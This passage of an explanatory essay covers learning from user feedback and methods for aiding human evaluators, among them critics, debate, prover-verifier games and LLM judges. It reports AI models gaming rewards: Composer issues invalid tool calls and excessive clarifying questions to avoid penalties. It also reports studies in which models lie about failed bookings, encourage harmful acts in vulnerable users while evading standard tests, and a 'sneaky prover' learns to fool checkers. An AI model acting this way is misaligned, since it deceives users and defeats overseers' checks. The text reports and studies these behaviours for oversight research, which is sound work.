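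This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show nothing when *p* is lower. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

The training method needs responses to the current version of the model, since people's reactions to an older version don't show how they would react to the new one's suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects responses and trains again. In 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours. RLinf, an open-source project, built its own version of the method for another code editor. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains that RLinf counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

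Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was mostly that users rejected fewer. If they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure the quality of the accepted code.

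### Agents that learn from live use

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours, after running tests to check that it hasn't become much worse. In a test with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is a better measure than whether someone pressed Tab, because the customer has had more time to find faults in the edit.

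Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a correctly formed instruction called a tool call. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call. Suppose a satisfied customer is worth 1, a dissatisfied one is worth −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a hard task. Attempting the task has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call has no penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

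Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward penalised bad code but not unwritten code. Customers often want an agent to check before it changes something, so each question could look sensible by itself. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, and changed the reward before edits became rare.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real customers than in simulated training, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Customers who need working code will complain, and the company can treat each trick as a bug report. This argument is convincing for faults that customers notice, but the company caught the excessive questions only by watching the overall rate of edits. Its monitoring and its customers' complaints would not necessarily expose a security flaw in code that causes no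 visible trouble.

### Learning which users to manipulate

When users rate a model's responses, the conversation gives the model information about the person judging it, which it wouldn't have with anonymous annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to exploit this information. They simulated the users with language models, since exposing real people to the results would have been costly and possibly unethical. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

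In one scenario, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see this and tended to give bad feedback if the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. It learned to encourage them.

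Real people would often reject such encouragement, so the researchers next made only 2% of users in the therapy scenario respond well to it. These users' background information hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

Even if only 2% of users are vulnerable, a model can score higher by treating them differently. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1, and the vulnerable users like harmful advice and dislike good advice, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful advice scores −0.96. Giving each group the advice it likes scores 1. The developer would see a small improvement in the average score and no sign that it came entirely from the most vulnerable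 users.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the change. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful advice. The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training, which improved the test scores but made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. They also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some scenarios. But in the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked more users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

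Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But simulated users may be easier to manipulate than people, and the researchers concede that at least one of their scenarios was unrealistic. Although the experiment doesn't measure how often a commercial product would develop this behaviour, it shows that a developer can't rule it out by checking average satisfaction, and that a model allowed to adapt to each user can treat a few of them badly.

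### The case for feedback from customers

Customers' feedback still has advantages that paid evaluation can't easily match. It comes from real tasks, so a developer doesn't have to guess what people want or write artificial prompts. Jackson and colleagues note that a computer is easy to simulate but the person giving it instructions is not, and live use removes the need to simulate that person. Customers also provide far more feedback than paid evaluators do. In one day, Cursor handles thousands of times as many requests as there were prompts in InstructGPT's rankings. However, this volume doesn't remove biases that customers share.

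Customers also have more reason than a hired reviewer to look for errors. The reviewer who picked the workbook with the chart lost nothing by missing the hidden row, but the customer hired staff because of it. The programmers in METR's first trial were responsible for the code they added to their own projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They overestimated how much time the tool saved, but they didn't trust everything it produced. In the GPT-4o episode, feedback from the wider public helped OpenAI recognise a fault within days that its own tests had missed.

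People harmed by an error can only give useful feedback on it if they can trace the harm to the output, which the customer with the £32 million workbook may never do. In a large company, the manager who renews a subscription may never use the product, and the employee who checks its mistakes may have no say in the renewal. Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than the customer. When a chatbot persuades someone that he has nothing to apologise for, some of the harm falls on the person he quarrelled with, who has no way to rate the response.

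## Can better procedures or AI assistance improve human judgement?

People can't report faults in an output they never see, so developers depend on evaluators who do see it. Developers can try to improve these evaluators' judgement by changing the task or by having another model help them.

### Changes to the task

The simplest change is to allow more time, but time helps most when people know what to look for. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had contractors review short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. The researchers attribute this first to how brief the contractors' reviews were, then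 to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

People judge answers much more accurately when they have a source that contains the right one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked people hard two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. People who couldn't see the story chose correctly 60% of the time. In an earlier study that used questions from the same collection, people who had the story chose correctly 89% of the time. The two studies used different people and questions, so the 29-point gap is only a rough measure of how much the text helps.

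Narrower questions can make evaluators more consistent. Contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study agreed more often about which review of a program was better when they had a description of a known bug to look for. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests that this works because a rubric replaces a vague overall impression with judgements about things people can observe. But someone has to know which things matter, as the accountant did when she wrote a rubric for the spreadsheet.

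Showing reviewers some items twice can identify those whose answers carry little information, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such checks into preference datasets. Suppose each reviewer sees ten pairs of workbooks twice. Dropping everyone who gives fewer than eight matching answers would remove about 94.5% of reviewers who guess, but only 7% of those who repeat each choice 90% of the time. It would not remove reviewers who are consistently wrong.

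Evaluators can also abstain. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Khan and colleagues measured a similar effect by asking judges how confident they were. When the researchers dropped judgements with less than 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to 94%, but only 65% of the questions remained. These figures imply that judges were right about 77% of the time on the dropped questions. Abstaining therefore discards many correct judgements and leaves the developer without labels for probably the hardest questions.

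### Critiques

A model can help an evaluator by pointing out possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries that answered a question about a passage. They had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then looked for faults, alone or with eight critiques from a model.

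Evaluators found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques, and they took about as long either way. To check whether they were just accepting more complaints, good or bad, the researchers asked the people who had written the flawed summaries to judge every complaint. The writers considered 71% of the complaints valid when evaluators had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra complaints were about as good as the rest.

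McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They compared several critiques of the altered code, and a reward model learned from their choices. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it, however convincing it sounded. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

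The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had called "flawless". In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second annotators who reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique found such a problem in 6% of cases. The comparison overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because the critic had already picked out the answers most likely to be faulty. Developers can still use the critic to choose which labels to check again.

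The critics also invented faults much more often than people did. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workbooks have a wrong total, and reviewers working alone notice 60 of them. A critic flags 160 of those 200 but also reports errors in 240 of the 800 correct ones. Reviewers who believe every report will make 280 mistakes (240 false alarms and 40 missed errors), compared with 140 when they worked alone. If they check the cell named in each report and dismiss the false reports, they will make only 40. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT often deleted its comments. Together they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working alone.

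Neither study trained a new model on the assisted judgements to see whether it turned out better. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a very small study, gives a hint of this. Four people who had read the same AI-written critique rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show whether the critique caused the agreement. When the AI scrutinised its own critique, it gave a rating of 8 and detected no failure modes.

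### Debate

A single AI critic may be wrong, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. Each model is rewarded for winning, which encourages it to expose the other's false claims. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could read the science-fiction story, but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, after reading any previous rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which one model argued for a single answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge or another model asked questions.

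| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then used best-of-*n*, with up to 16 candidates, to select more persuasive arguments. These made a language-model judge more accurate when it heard two debaters, but less accurate when it heard only one advocate. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference.

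These results depend on the quotation tool. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to support it, and the judge could not check. Also, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the text.

Later experiments tested topics on which people already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate made people 6.9% more accurate about COVID-19 claims, while a single advocate made them 1.3% less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they heard a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard one advocate.

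The gain from debate is less impressive because the judges started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% confidence interval for the final figure at roughly 47% to 68%. Pooling people's answers after the debate and weighting them by confidence gave a better result, with the groups right 65.3% of the time. Discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

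Language models that were weaker than the debaters got mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate and one disagreed with the other two, that copy abandoned a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A developer that wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model rather than another copy of the same one.

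### Training for answers that are easy to check

Critiques and debates help people judge an answer after a model has written it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried in 2024 to train a model to write answers that are easier to check in the first place. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, uses school mathematics problems with known answers and three roles:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
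2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The sneaky prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The researchers repeat these steps, so the verifier has to learn to recognize each new set of misleading solutions. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. Training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to follow.

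The same process therefore also produced a model that was better at fooling people. The two provers differ in whether the reward requires a correct answer, and the developer can enforce that requirement only where it has a verifiable reward or some other access to ground truth.

Debate can also provide a training signal, but the 2026 results that Carro and colleagues cite are mixed. In one study, training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary AI feedback.

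### Replacing the person with an LLM judge

A model that can advise evaluators may also be able to replace some of them. Developers usually validate an LLM judge by giving it the same instructions as human annotators and measuring how well its answers match theirs. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models this way on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. They measured agreement using kappa for categories, such as safe or unsafe, and a rank correlation for scores. They also measured how well one person matched the pooled human answer where several people had judged each item.

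GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, at 0.50, and tied for the highest average kappa, at 0.28. The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | GPT-4o with people | One person with the pooled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Computer-generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Chatbot replies in the Topical Chat dataset | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
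| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Models sometimes refused to judge unsafe material, and the researchers replaced those refusals with random answers, which pull kappa towards zero and so can't explain a negative score. Models also agreed with non-experts more than with experts on scoring tasks, and agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. Both are bad signs for a developer that wants expert judgement of AI outputs. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a developer would still need to test its judge on each new kind of task.

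High agreement isn't enough either, since people and models may agree because they share a bias. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of the workbooks that contain the hidden row. A judge that rejects all of those workbooks will agree with the reviewers only 30% of the time, while one that accepts them all will agree 70% of the time. A developer that chooses the judge with the higher agreement will pick the one that always misses the error. Training a judge on the reviewers' choices also teaches it their shared mistakes, which is a risk with Arena's AutoEval too.

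To avoid this circularity, the developer needs some items whose faults it knows independently. These can be code with deliberately inserted bugs or problems that someone has already solved by a slower method. McAleese and colleagues caution that inserted bugs differ from the errors models make naturally, so a judge could be good at finding inserted bugs but bad at finding natural errors.

### Testing help when evaluators don't know the answer

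Developers most want help with questions that nobody available can answer, but they can't tell whether the help works without knowing the answer. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to test it, now called sandwiching, which uses a model that knows more than the people judging it but less than a group of experts. Non-experts judge the model's answers with and without help, and the experts then check which judgements were right.

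Khan and colleagues' experiment has this form, except that people who had read the story took the place of the experts. It can also be used to measure how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the help closes. Language-model judges were right 48% of the time unaided, 76% with debate and 92.5% when they could read the story, so debate closed about 63% of the gap.

A fair test must also compare the assisted person with the model working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help judges who see answers from a system they know is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". If a model is right on 90 of 100 two-option questions, someone who accepts every answer scores 90%. Someone who overrules the model ten times does better only if at least six of those answers were wrong. In 2022 work by Bowman and others, which McAleese and colleagues cite, people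 working with a model did beat both the model alone and unaided people on two sets of questions.

Sandwiching can't show whether the assistance would still work on a model that knows more than every expert. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate of the four when the overseen system was stronger than its overseer by a fixed margin, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

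### Is judging easier than producing?

All these methods assume that people can judge an answer they couldn't have produced. This is clearly true for some problems. A logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10³⁰ possible solutions, but anyone can check a proposed one clause by clause.

Most work doesn't come with such a check. A reviewer who is told that row 14 of a workbook is hidden and counted twice can confirm it in seconds. To confirm that the workbook has no errors, she has to check every formula and every source, which could take as long as building it. A good critic can therefore help a lot by finding faults for the reviewer to confirm, but if the critic finds none, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

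Saunders and colleagues tested the assumption on models by comparing how well they could write an answer, tell whether an answer was flawed and describe the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. But models could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed without explaining why, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap shrank as models grew. An unexplained warning is less useful for human oversight than an explained one, because the evaluator has to search the whole answer to check it.

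### When an argument helps a judge

An explanation can also persuade people without making them more accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

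The debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed its lead but didn't remove it. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of 294 words almost instantly.

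The AI seems to have won largely by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims was closely correlated with how far they moved people. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Most of the effect faded over the following months, which is too late to help an evaluator who records a verdict within minutes.

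Policies have no correct answer, so the study measures how far people moved and not whether they became more accurate. A simple formula connects the two. Suppose a single advocate argues for the right answer half the time. Let *t* be the share of judges who accept its answer when it is right, and *f* the share who accept it when it is wrong:

accuracy = ½ + (*t* − *f*) / 2

Suppose half the conclusions judges assess are true, and judges accept 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. They are then right 70% of the time. If a more persuasive advocate raises these rates to 90% and 50%, accuracy stays at 70%. If the rates rise to 90% and 70%, accuracy falls to 60%. An argument helps a judge only if it widens the gap between the two rates.

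In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive arguments helped judges only when the speaker had an opponent. Their debates also had verified quotations and a 900-word limit, so a debater couldn't overwhelm the judge with claims as Hackenburg and colleagues' AI could. These two studies don't show how much each safeguard contributed. To find out, researchers could randomly assign persuaders to the true or false side of questions with known answers, then vary whether they face an opponent, how much they may write and whether the judge can check their evidence.
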